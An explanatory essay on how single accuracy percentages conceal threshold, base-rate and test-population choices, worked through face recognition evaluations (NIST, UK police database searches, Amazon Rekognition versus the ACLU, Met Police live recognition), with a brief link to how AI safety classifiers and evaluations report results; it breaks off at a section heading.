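# How Headline Accuracy Figures Hide Threshold Choices, and What AI Safety Evaluations Should Report

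## What does an accuracy percentage leave out?

A system's accuracy is the share of cases it classifies correctly. People often quote this figure for detectors, which are systems that pick out one kind of case from many others, such as spam from ordinary mail, a tumour from healthy tissue, a wanted person from a crowd, or a dangerous request from the harmless ones a chatbot receives. The cases a detector should pick out are its targets. An accuracy of 99% is little evidence that a detector is good, because a detector that finds every target and one that finds none can both have that accuracy.

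Face recognition is a good example because its errors have a long public record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software since 2000, as laboratory director Chuck Romine told Congress in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* in January 2020. Developers anywhere may submit an algorithm, and NIST publishes the results under the developer's name.

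### From a score to a decision

A detector gives each case a numerical score for how much it looks like a target, then compares that score with a threshold, a cut-off that somebody has chosen. A score at or above the threshold counts as a yes. NIST (2019) used this rule to decide which comparisons counted as matches in its study of demographic effects.

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes how face recognition software scores the similarity of two photographs. The software finds and crops the face in each photograph. A neural network then turns each face into a template, which is a list of numbers, and a comparator gives the similarity of the two templates a single score. Developers train the network so that two photographs of one person score high and photographs of different people score low, whatever the lighting, expression or angle. No two photographs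 of a face are identical, so the software can't require an exact match as a password check does, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a match.

Each developer scores matches on its own scale, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a match. Scales from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 are common, but the National Academies also list scales from 0 to 19,000, from 2 to 3 and from 0.6 to 0.9. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, gives several algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored the pair at 0.4118, which is a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high on that algorithm. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave a higher score, 0.562, but Grother counts it as a failure because about one in 500 pairs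 of different people would reach it.

A low score does not prove that two faces belong to different people, because a badly blurred photograph of the right person can score as low as a sharp photograph of the wrong one. Sometimes there is no score, because the camera took no usable picture or the software could extract nothing from it. A reader would want to know whether an accuracy figure counts such cases. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, combine these failures with recognition errors when they compare algorithms, since an algorithm could otherwise look better by skipping hard photographs.

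The system's owner sets the threshold, often on the supplier's advice, so it isn't a property of the algorithm. Grother describes it as the means by which the owner implements a policy. One of Grother's diagrams shows a search in which the most similar faces in the database score 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626, followed by five candidates with lower scores. With the same photographs, software and scores, the owner gets one candidate if the threshold is 3.0, and all eight if it is zero and the owner asks for up to eight.

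### Four outcomes, five rates

Once the threshold is in place, every decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Score at or above the threshold: the system flags the case | Score below the threshold: the system does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **The case is a target** | True positive (a hit) | False negative (a miss) |
| **The case is not a target** | False positive (a false alarm) | True negative |

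Write TP, FN, FP and TN for the number of cases in each box. The usual rates are then fractions with different denominators:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system decides correctly: (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN).
- The true positive rate is the share of real targets that the system flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system flags: FP / (FP + TN).
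- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real targets: TP / (TP + FP).
- The base rate is the share of real targets among all the cases the system sees: (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN).

An operating point consists of a threshold and the true positive and false positive rates it produces. Unlike these quantities, which describe the detector, the base rate describes the cases.

Precision and the true positive rate are easy to confuse. A true positive rate of 90% means the system flags nine out of ten targets. A precision of 90% means nine out of ten flagged cases are targets, which is what matters to someone the system has flagged. When targets are rare, a detector with a high true positive rate often has very low precision.

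A detector can have high accuracy without finding a single target. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are targets, a base rate of 1%. A detector that flags nothing is right about the 990 non-targets and wrong about the 10 targets, so its accuracy is 99% and its true positive rate is zero. Its precision is undefined because there are no flagged cases to divide by.

Suppose another detector goes through the same 1,000 cases, flags all 10 targets, and wrongly flags 10 of the others. It classifies 10 targets and 980 non-targets correctly, 990 cases in all, so its accuracy is also 99%. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is about 1%. Anyone who needs a detector would prefer this one to the one that flags nothing, but the two have the same accuracy.

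The coincidence has a simple explanation. With *b* for the base rate,

accuracy = *b* × true positive rate + (1 − *b*) × (1 − false positive rate).

When *b* is 0.01, performance on the targets carries one hundredth of the total weight. Finding all of them instead of none raises accuracy by only one percentage point, and false alarms on about 1% of the non-targets cancel that gain. If 500 of the 1,000 cases had been targets, the detector that flags nothing would have been 50% accurate, and its failure would have been obvious.

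Accuracy is a good enough summary when targets and non-targets are about equally common and a miss does about as much harm as a false alarm. In other cases, one could give the targets more weight, but any weight is a judgement about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. That judgement will be different for a phone than for a police watchlist.

### Comparing two faces and searching for one

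Face recognition does two jobs, and what counts as a "case" depends on which of them the software is doing.

One-to-one comparison, or verification, checks a claim of identity by comparing two photographs. A passport gate compares the traveller's live image with the one on the passport's chip, and a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. Each case is a pair of photographs. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between photographs of different people that the system classifies as matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that score below the threshold.

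In one-to-many search, or identification, the software compares one photograph with a whole database and ranks the people in it by similarity. Each search counts as one case. A search is mated if the person in the photograph is in the database and non-mated otherwise. According to Grother and colleagues, a mated search should return the right person in first place with a high score, and a non-mated search should return nobody with a high score. The right answer to a non-mated search is therefore usually an empty list.

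In this setting, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person at or above the threshold. NIST more often reports its complement, the miss rate. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return anyone at or above the threshold.

An accuracy figure can cover mated searches and omit non-mated ones. Many academic benchmarks do this by design. They search only for people who are in the database, and they define "accuracy" as the share of searches that rank the right person first. Grother and colleagues object that this measure counts a weak hit as much as a strong one and does not account for the need, in many real applications, to raise the threshold to limit false positives. Suppose that an algorithm scores perfectly on such a benchmark and its owner sets the threshold at zero. Every non-mated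 search will return candidates, all of them wrong, so the FPIR is 100%. Police investigators commonly use face search with a threshold of zero and have a human reviewer sort through the candidates, so the accuracy of the whole process depends on the reviewer as well as the software.

Moreover, a false match rate from one-to-one tests can look far more reassuring than it should when the software goes on to search a database. A non-mated search gives a false match as many chances to occur as there are people in the database. If each comparison carries the same small risk, and the comparisons are independent, then for a database of *N* people

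FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*,

which is close to *N* × FMR as long as that product is small. Grother works this out for a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with an algorithm set to a false match rate of one in a million. The chance that an innocent visitor sets off an alarm is then 500 in a million, or one in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino can expect about five false alarms. "One in a million" was true of each comparison, but the casino's staff have to deal with visitors. The formula is not universal, as Grother adds, since some algorithms keep the FPIR roughly constant as the database grows.

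### Grother's objection to a single percentage

According to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*, Grother said in a 2018 interview that nobody can state the accuracy of a face recognition algorithm as a single percentage. There are two error rates, the false match rate and the false non-match rate, and the harm each error does depends on the use. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner has the nuisance of trying again, but if it accepts a stranger, it is insecure. In a search for a known threat, a false match may mean a false accusation, and a missed match means that the system has failed at its only purpose. Combining the two errors into a single percentage requires a fixed weighting, but their relative importance changes with the use.

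The uses also differ in how often the person scanned is a true match. Grother (2020), in *Facial Recognition Performance and Its Measurement*, compares three of them. A pharmacy that verifies the identity of staff who dispense drugs makes hundreds of comparisons a day, nearly all of them genuine. A miss is an inconvenience, while a false match may let somebody commit prescription fraud. When an airline boards passengers by face, almost everyone scanned is in its database. If the software misses someone, staff check that passenger's papers. A false match might let a stowaway aboard, but Grother rates the consequences as low because the airline has a passenger list and the rightful passenger may also turn up. A stadium with a watchlist scans tens of thousands of faces a day, and almost none of them belong to anyone on the list. Its false positives fall on bystanders, who may face a wrongful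 enforcement action. The same algorithm at the same threshold would produce different numbers of false alarms in these three places, and the false alarms would harm different people.

Grother's 2026 slides state that a face search will succeed 100% of the time, provided that the algorithm is recent and leading, the person is in the database, the photograph there is not too old, and the image is of reasonable quality and has not been manipulated. Grother adds caveats about twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks, demographic groups and the details of the application. The percentage is uninformative without these conditions. The National Academies also hold that no one-line answer is possible. They report that with the leading algorithms of 2023, 99.9% of searches in a database of 12 million police mugshots return the correct entry, but these were photographs of cooperative subjects under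 mostly ideal conditions. Accuracy can fall sharply elsewhere, so they say that any measurement of it must include an account of how the photographs were taken.

Grother criticizes press and academic coverage of face recognition for omitting false positives and for failing to distinguish them from false negatives. Evaluators of biometric systems avoid both problems by plotting the false positive rate against the false negative rate.

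A bare accuracy percentage leaves out three choices that affect it: the threshold, the share of targets among the test cases, and the test population, meaning the people, images, prompts or tasks used to measure accuracy. The share of targets sets the test's base rate, which may be very different from the base rate in use.

Figures about the safety of AI systems have the same problem. A safety classifier is a model that scores the requests a chatbot receives or the outputs it produces, so that the operator can block or review the harmful ones. It also needs a threshold, and very few of the messages it scores may be harmful. Tests of an AI model's behavior or capabilities also reduce many results to one percentage or verdict. The testers choose the prompts and tasks, as well as the rule for what counts as a failure or a pass.

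## How much does moving the threshold change the result?

British police search for unknown faces in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. In October 2025 the UK's national measurement institute reported the search software's error rates at five thresholds. Moving from the highest threshold to the lowest raised the share of people the software found from 91.9% to 99.8%, and the share of searches that wrongly returned somebody from zero to almost a third.

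### The same software at five thresholds

The figures come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec software used to search the police database. The laboratory searched with photographs of 401 volunteers, including custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures, ordinary camera shots and selfies. The test database held about 180,000 police custody photographs of other people. It also held a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, called mated searches, but not in 3,914 non-mated searches.

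The last two columns below restate the laboratory's rates as counts.

| Threshold | True positive rate (TPIR) | False positive rate (FPIR) | People missed per 1,000 mated searches | False positives per 1,000 non-mated searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 2 | 326 |

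Lowering the threshold finds more people, but the number of false positives for each extra person found rises steeply. In 1,000 mated and 1,000 non-mated searches, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 55 more people and adds 2 false positives. The step from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 16 more people and adds 25 false positives, and the step to 0.75 finds 5 more and adds 104. The step to 0.70 finds only 3 more people and adds 195 false positives, or 65 for each extra person found. By then nearly all the true matches already score above the threshold, so lowering it finds few more people but lets in scores that strangers commonly reach.

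These are counts of searches, and one search can return several wrong people. The laboratory allowed up to 200 candidates per search, so 326 false positives could give an officer far more than 326 wrong faces to look at.

Overall accuracy hides much of this. Across all 7,427 searches, the laboratory's rates imply an accuracy of 98.7% at a threshold of 0.85 and 98.1% at 0.80, but the lower threshold produces more than ten times as many false positives.

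The zero in the top row is also uncertain. If the true false positive rate were about one in 1,300, 3,914 independent searches would still produce no false positives one time in twenty. The searches involved only 401 people, so they were not fully independent, and the real uncertainty is wider. The laboratory also excluded comparisons between two volunteers who were identical twins, whose photographs matched each other with scores as high as those for two photographs of one person. Including these comparisons might have produced false positives.

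The highest figure in the evaluation, 99.91%, comes from searches with no threshold at all. In 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches, the right person came first in the list. In two of the other three, the right person came second, and in the third the software could not extract a face from the photograph. Counting the top two candidates instead of the top one raises the figure to 99.97%.

That is a very good result for ranking. But with no threshold, every non-mated search returns wrong people. With lists of 200 candidates, 1,000 such searches would produce 200,000 wrong entries. The run that scores 99.91% on mated searches is only about 47% accurate over all 7,427 searches. The National Physical Laboratory states that the unthresholded figure describes only mated searches, and that understanding non-mated searches requires looking at both rates at a suitable threshold.

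Since score scales differ between algorithms, a threshold of 0.80 here has nothing to do with 80% on Amazon's software, which comes up below.

### Curves, and the single numbers drawn from them

The table has five rows, but an owner can set the threshold anywhere, so evaluators often plot the whole range as a curve. Each point on the curve is one operating point.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, with each point showing the rates at one threshold. If the threshold is so high that nothing reaches it, both rates are zero and the point is in the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right. A good detector's curve climbs almost straight up the left edge before it turns right, while the curve for a detector that guesses at random follows the diagonal.

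A detection error trade-off (DET) curve contains the same information, with the miss rate in place of the true positive rate. Its axes usually have a logarithmic or similar scale that spreads out small values. This matters for good detectors. On an ordinary ROC plot of the police software, the thresholds 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 would all sit in the leftmost 3% of the picture, almost on top of one another. On a logarithmic axis, false positive rates of 0.2% and 2.7% are more than a factor of ten apart and look it. (A rate of exactly zero has no place on such an axis.)

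A curve is awkward to put in a headline, so people reduce it to a number such as the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false positive rate. For the police software, that threshold lies between two rows of the table. At 0.85 the miss rate is 2.6% and the false positive rate is 0.2%; at 0.80 they are 1.0% and 2.7%. Interpolation gives an equal error rate of roughly 1.5%, at a threshold a little above 0.80.

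Hardly anyone has a reason to run a system at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, since the two errors rarely do equal harm. A buyer also can't work out from the equal error rate how the system performs at other thresholds. Suppose a stadium is choosing between two algorithms for its watchlist, both with an equal error rate of 1.5%. If it raises each threshold until only one non-target in 1,000 is wrongly matched, one algorithm might miss 3% of the people on the watchlist and the other 30%.

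The other common summary is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, and it runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, which makes it useful to developers comparing algorithms before anyone has decided how to use them.

The area under the ROC curve is a poor guide to performance in any particular use because it averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates from zero to 100%, most of which no owner would accept. Joining the laboratory's five points and its unthresholded result with straight lines gives an area of about 0.997. Roughly two thirds of that area comes from false positive rates above 32.6%, beyond the loosest setting in the table.

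In an extreme case, a detector can have an area under the curve of 0.99 and still find no targets at a strict threshold. Suppose it scores 1% of non-targets above every target and the other 99% below every target. Any threshold that keeps the false positive rate below 1% then misses every target, so the detector is useless to an owner who can tolerate only one false alarm per 1,000 non-targets.

A third way to get one number from a curve is to fix the false positive rate and quote the true positive rate there. This at least identifies an operating point, provided the reader is told the fixed rate. The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns*, a trade body's defence of the technology, gives the leading algorithm in a June 2026 NIST report an accuracy of 99.94% "at a false negative error rate of 0.0001%". That cannot be right,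 since a system that missed only 0.0001% of true matches would find 99.9999% of them. The association's note further down shows that it means a false *match* rate of one in a million. With the wrong label, the sentence gives two inconsistent figures for missed matches and none for false matches, the error that leads to false accusations.

### What "over 99% of searches" implies

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the laboratory's test and published a short account alongside the full results. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), at the setting police use, the software would return a match "in over 99% of searches" if the true match was in the database. The *Summary* gives neither the threshold nor the false positive rate. In February 2026 a Home Office minister repeated the figure to Parliament in a written answer, *Biometrics* (Hanson, 2026), giving it as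 99% of searches where the database held a correct match.

Both statements specify that the person is in the database, so they accurately describe mated searches. But people could easily take "over 99% of searches" to mean all searches, and neither statement includes a figure for searches where the person isn't in the database. The omission is more striking in Hanson's answer because it does include a false alert rate for another police system, live cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. That rate is one in 6,000 with 10,000 images on the list.

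A reader can estimate the police threshold from the laboratory's table. The software found 91.9% of people at 0.90 and 97.4% at 0.85, so neither threshold fits the phrase "over 99%". At 0.80 it found 99.0%, a rounded figure that could be slightly above or below 99%. The police threshold was therefore probably about 0.80 or lower. If so, the false positive rate at that threshold on the laboratory's test was at least about 2.7%, and it could have been 13.1%, 32.6% or, with no threshold, 100%.

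The Home Office has not confirmed this inference, but other evidence in the summary points the same way. The Home Office acknowledges that at the police setting the software was more likely, in some circumstances, to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences in false positives between groups at 0.85, but several at 0.80.

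Thresholds of 0.80 and 0.70 both satisfy "about 99% or more", but they could produce very different numbers of errors. Police run about 25,000 searches of the database a month, according to the Home Office. If half of those were non-mated and the laboratory's rates held in practice, about 340 searches a month would return wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.80, and about 4,100 would at 0.70.

### The higher threshold that lasted a month

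Police chiefs had already tried a higher threshold. The laboratory gave the Home Office its first findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Citing documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the software's bias in September 2024. The council then ordered a higher threshold, which made the bias much smaller but cut the share of searches that produced potential matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

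According to the council's documents, the change had a significant negative effect on "operational effectiveness", and the forces thought a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". Their view reflects a reasonable argument for tolerating false positives in investigations. Missing a suspect may leave a crime unsolved, whereas the people who check the results are supposed to rule out a wrong candidate. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review any match by eye, and that a match counts as intelligence, never as evidence. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

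Pete Fussey, a professor who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that wrong matches divert police time as well as harming the people misidentified. In a statement from the campaign group Liberty (2025), Charlie Whelton called it deeply troubling that police had kept using a system they knew was biased. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is hard to interpret because, as Wilding and Boffey note, nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match.

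The National Physical Laboratory evaluated only the software's output and put the operators' ability to correct bias outside its scope. Its results therefore do not show how far human review makes a low threshold safe, which would need separate testing.

The dispute was over what Grother treats as a policy choice, and the police make that choice themselves. In a later written answer, *Police*, Jones (2026) explained that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets one threshold for all forces on the council's behalf, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. When Wilding and Boffey asked for the current threshold, the Home Office and the council refused to disclose it.

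The police figure, which fell from 56% to 14%, is the share of all searches that return anybody. The laboratory's true positive rate is the share of mated searches that find the right person, and it falls by only eight percentage points even when the threshold rises all the way from 0.70 to 0.90. Because the two percentages measure different things, the larger fall in the police figure doesn't show that the laboratory's results were badly wrong or that the forces were exaggerating.

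Raising the threshold can cut the share of police searches with a potential match from 56% to 14% by removing only errors or only correct results, as two invented cases show. In the first, 14 of every 100 searches are for people in the database, and the software finds all 14 at both thresholds. It also returns wrong candidates in 42 of the other 86 searches at the lower threshold, but in none of them at the higher one. In the second, 56 of every 100 searches are for people in the database, and there are no false positives at either threshold. The software finds all 56 people at the lower threshold and only 14 at the higher one.

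The lost matches were presumably a mix of false matches and real leads, but the reported percentages don't show how many were of each kind. Critics therefore can't use them to show that most were false, nor can the forces use them to show that most were real leads. Somebody would have to follow up a sample of the lost matches and count how many were correct.

Real searches also often use poorer photographs than the laboratory test did. The volunteers' photographs were in focus, showed the whole face, and had about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police often have a frame from a security camera or a doorbell. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality, so a system's owner may have to adjust the threshold to suit the use. If blurred photographs of the right person tend to score lower, a high threshold will discard more true matches in police searches than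 it did in the laboratory. The database photographs can also be poor. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes a joint review in which Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate judged a sizeable portion of the custody images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for facial recognition.

The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's. By the formula behind Grother's casino example, the 0.2% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would grow to nearly 20% with 19 million photographs. Not every algorithm follows that formula, so the figure only illustrates how far the table's error rates might be from those police get in practice.

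### Amazon, the ACLU and the default setting

In the British case, the police knew the threshold had changed. In an American dispute, the two sides tested the same product at different thresholds and drew opposite conclusions.

*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a test that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran in July 2018 on Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon was selling to police. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it with official pictures of every member of Congress, using Amazon's default settings. The software matched 28 members with photographs of other people.

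Amazon replied the next day that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold. According to an excerpt of its response in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), the default was 80%, which Amazon considered suitable for many general uses, but it recommended 99% for public safety. Amazon had not been entirely consistent about this. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reports that an Amazon spokesperson said police customers were advised to use at least 95%, and that 80% was acceptable for photographs of "hot dogs, chairs, animals".

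Amazon also reran the test with a 99% threshold and a much larger database, which the Security Industry Association put at 850,000 images. Amazon found no false matches.

Both results can be correct. The ACLU searched for 535 people at the default threshold and got 28 false matches, a false positive rate of about 5%. This fairly represented what a customer would get without changing the settings, and nothing had stopped police customers from using the default.

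The test did not show how the software would perform at the setting Amazon recommended for police. The Security Industry Association notes that the ACLU did not publish the scores of the false matches, so readers could not tell how many would have remained at a higher threshold. The association also objects that the ACLU did not indicate whether it had put genuine photographs of the members in the database, since without them any match would have been false.

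This second objection is weaker than it sounds, because searching for people who are not in a database is the standard way to measure false positives, and the National Physical Laboratory did it 3,914 times. The design cannot measure how often the software finds the right person, so we can't infer from 28 wrong matches whether overall accuracy is high or low.

Amazon's test had the same gap, and it mattered more there. Raising a threshold reduces false matches in any system, and a threshold that no score could reach would eliminate them. Police would want to know how many wanted people Rekognition misses at 99%, which a repeat of the ACLU's experiment could not measure. Datanami's *Novetta Analyzes Amazon Rekognition Biometric Performance* summarises an assessment by the technology company Novetta, in which Rekognition correctly identified about 90% of subjects in relatively small databases.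 Novetta judged that Amazon had calibrated the service to avoid false positives, even if that meant a relatively high rate of misses. That assessment doesn't give the miss rate at 99% either, but it suggests that Amazon's result of zero false matches came with more missed matches.

Comparitech, a technology review site, tested Rekognition at thresholds between those of the two sides. It searched for 1,959 American and British politicians in four sets of 25,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched 12 of the politicians at a threshold of 90% and none at 95%. So false matches disappeared well below Amazon's 99%, at least for clear official portraits and databases of that size. Results might differ for blurred images from street cameras, and these figures too cover only false matches.

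The argument resumed in 2019, when the ACLU of Massachusetts reported that Rekognition had falsely matched 27 professional athletes with arrest photographs. Amazon again objected that the ACLU had used a threshold of 80% instead of 99%, according to Biometric Update's *Researcher discusses facts related to media narratives about facial recognition 'bias'*. It added that police almost always use the software to narrow the field for a human reviewer.

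Those two replies partly conflict. A threshold of 99% reduces false matches, but it also shortens the list and may drop the person the police are looking for. A human reviewer is most useful with a longer list, which requires a lower threshold and includes more wrong faces. British forces had both safeguards for about a month in 2024, then asked to return to the longer list.

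## How can one system be called 99.9% accurate and 81% wrong?

Even at a fixed threshold, the same errors can produce a very low error rate or a very high one. In 2019, London's Metropolitan Police put the error rate of its live face recognition system, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, at 0.1%. By that measure, the system was 99.9% accurate. The press reported that same year that it was wrong 81% of the time.

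The police divided the number of wrong matches by the number of people scanned, while the 81% came from dividing by the number of matches, as Paul Bischoff of Comparitech explained in Silicon UK's *Facial Recognition Used By Police Fails To Correctly ID Suspects*. Bischoff thought dividing by matches was closer to how most people judge accuracy, and called the police figure "hugely inflated and deceptive". That is too harsh on the calculation, since both rates are worth knowing, but a reader who saw only one would have badly misjudged the system.

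### What happened to the 42 alerts

The 81% comes from the work of two University of Essex researchers, Fussey and Murray. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) describes the last six of the force's ten trials, which they observed between June 2018 and February 2019.

The software raised 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray excluded three that came before officers were in position on the street and one repeat match of the same person, which left 42. For each alert, officers in a control room compared the camera image with the watchlist photograph. They rejected 16 of the 42 as not credible and sent colleagues after the other 26 people. Four got away, usually into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22 and checked their identities. The software had matched eight of them correctly and 14 incorrectly.

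Of the 34 alerts behind the 81%, identity checks proved 14 wrong, and nobody checked the other 20. Fussey and Murray warn that although the software was *verifiably* correct on eight occasions, it may have been correct more often. The university kept this distinction in its press release, *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019), but Silicon UK's article says that 81% of the "suspects" flagged were innocent.

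The share of wrong alerts depends on how one treats the unchecked ones.

| What counts as a wrong alert | Calculation | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that an identity check disproved | 14 of 42 | 33% |
| Alerts that control room officers rejected | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Disproved alerts, among completed checks only | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Disproved and rejected alerts together | 30 of 42 | 71% |
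| Every alert not verified as correct | 34 of 42 | 81% |

The 38% comes from a rule that reviewers of South Wales Police's trials had used, which counts an alert as false if the operator judges it false. In London, that rule would count 14 matches as correct even though identity checks had disproved them. Fussey and Murray prefer the 64% because it includes only people whose identity was established.

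The true share was probably near the top of the range. Some of the rejected alerts would have been obvious errors, such as a mismatch of age or sex, and if the officers were right about all 16, the share lies between 71% and 81%. But their judgement was not very good, since 14 of the 22 alerts they believed and managed to check were wrong. This shows that they accepted many false matches, but it is weaker evidence on whether they also rejected true ones.

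### Why a low error rate can produce mostly wrong alerts

The police figure and the Essex figure are compatible. If 34 false alerts amounted to 0.1% of the faces, the cameras scanned about 34,000 people, almost none of whom were on the watchlist. With that many people scanned, a small error rate can easily produce more false alerts than correct ones, even if the system recognizes most of a dozen wanted people.

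Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real targets, makes this exact. Let *p* be the base rate, here the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. Let *t* be the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. A randomly chosen passer-by is on the list and sets off an alert with probability *pt*. The same passer-by is not on the list but sets off an alert anyway with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Correct alerts as a share of all alerts are then

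precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Realistic values for *t* and *f* come from an earlier National Physical Laboratory test of the London software. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that previous versions of the software found about 72% of the people on the list and raised false alerts for about 0.1% of everyone else.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera with those rates, and one in 100 is on the watchlist. The software finds 720 of the 1,000 listed people and wrongly flags 99 of the other 99,000, so its precision is 88%. If only one in 10,000 is on the list, the software finds about 7 of the 10 listed people and wrongly flags about 100 of the rest, so its precision is 7%. Precision drops because a smaller share of the passers-by are on the list, even though the software, camera and threshold are the same.

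The formula is easier to remember as odds. An alert multiplies the odds that a person is on the watchlist by *t*/*f*, which is 720 in this example. That is strong evidence, but if the odds started at one to 9,999, they end at about one to 14. We can also work backwards to estimate the base rate in the London trials, where eight alerts were correct and 34 were wrong. The same *t* and *f* would produce about that ratio if one passer-by in 3,000 was on the list.

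### Ten false alerts among three million faces

The force's results have since improved greatly. Its annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 lists 3,147,436 faces, 2,077 alerts and 10 false alerts, so false alerts were 0.0003% of faces and 0.48% of alerts. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the Metropolitan Police's announcement of the report, gives only the smaller percentage. It also says that officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each.

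Several things had changed since the trials:

- **The algorithm.** NEC remained the supplier, but the observed trials used its NeoFace M20 algorithm, and by 2022 the force was using NeoFace V4. The force had also brought in apparently better cameras before its last two trials.
- **The threshold.** In a 2026 statement, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force gives its threshold as at least 0.6 and typically 0.64. The default for the software that Mansfield tested was 0.6.
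- **The watchlist.** In the trials that Fussey and Murray observed, it held between 306 and 2,401 people. The force's deployment log, the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), shows lists of about 15,000 to 19,000.

The records don't separate the effects of these changes. A longer watchlist raises the chance that a stranger resembles somebody on it, but it also raises the base rate, because more of the people walking past are listed. Correct alerts rose from roughly one in 4,000 faces in the trials, if the estimate of 34,000 faces is right, to one in 1,500. That alone would have lifted precision only from 19% to about 40%. The rest of the improvement came from false alerts becoming about 300 times rarer per face.

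Deployment records cited by South East Londoner, a local news site, show that false alerts still made up 87.5% of all alerts in 2020, after the trials, and 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure is based on little data because the force used the system only three times that year.

Unchecked alerts matter much less than they did. By mid-October, the 2026 log records about 2,880 alerts, of which 17 were confirmed as false. It lists about 50 more as true but unconfirmed. If every one of those was in fact wrong, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%, whereas in the trials the unchecked alerts left a range from 33% to 81%. (A few rows of the log don't add up, so these totals are approximate.)

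A critic can still get a large percentage from the recent figures by changing what counts as a success. In BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Police made 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts, or 46%, which roughly supports her claim. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the technology, similarly compares 925 people whom police stopped in 2025 and took no further action against with 1,130 whom they arrested.

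Very few of those 925 can have been mistaken identities, because the force reported only 12 false alerts that year. Watchlists also include people under court orders, and officers may stop them to check that they are complying. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The software had recognised the other 27 correctly. It is fair to ask whether the police should have stopped them, but that question is about the watchlist, not the software's error rate.

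### The same false alert rate with no correct alerts

In 2026 the British Transport Police tried live face recognition at some of London's busiest railway stations. According to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), which cites the newspaper *Metro*, the cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false.

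One error in 330,000 is 0.0003%, the rate the Metropolitan Police had proudly announced eight months earlier. But errors made up 100% of the alerts. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of correct alerts, the stations would have had more than 200.

The zero could mean that nobody on the watchlist came past, or that listed people did and the software missed them, since either would make *pt*, the first term in the precision formula, zero. The published totals fit both explanations. They are also too small to give a reliable rate of false alerts, since a count of one could easily have been zero or three. Big Brother Watch calls the figures "laughable", which is understandable if the aim was to catch wanted people, but they are not evidence that the software confuses faces more often than the Metropolitan Police's does.

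### How the length of the watchlist changes the error rate

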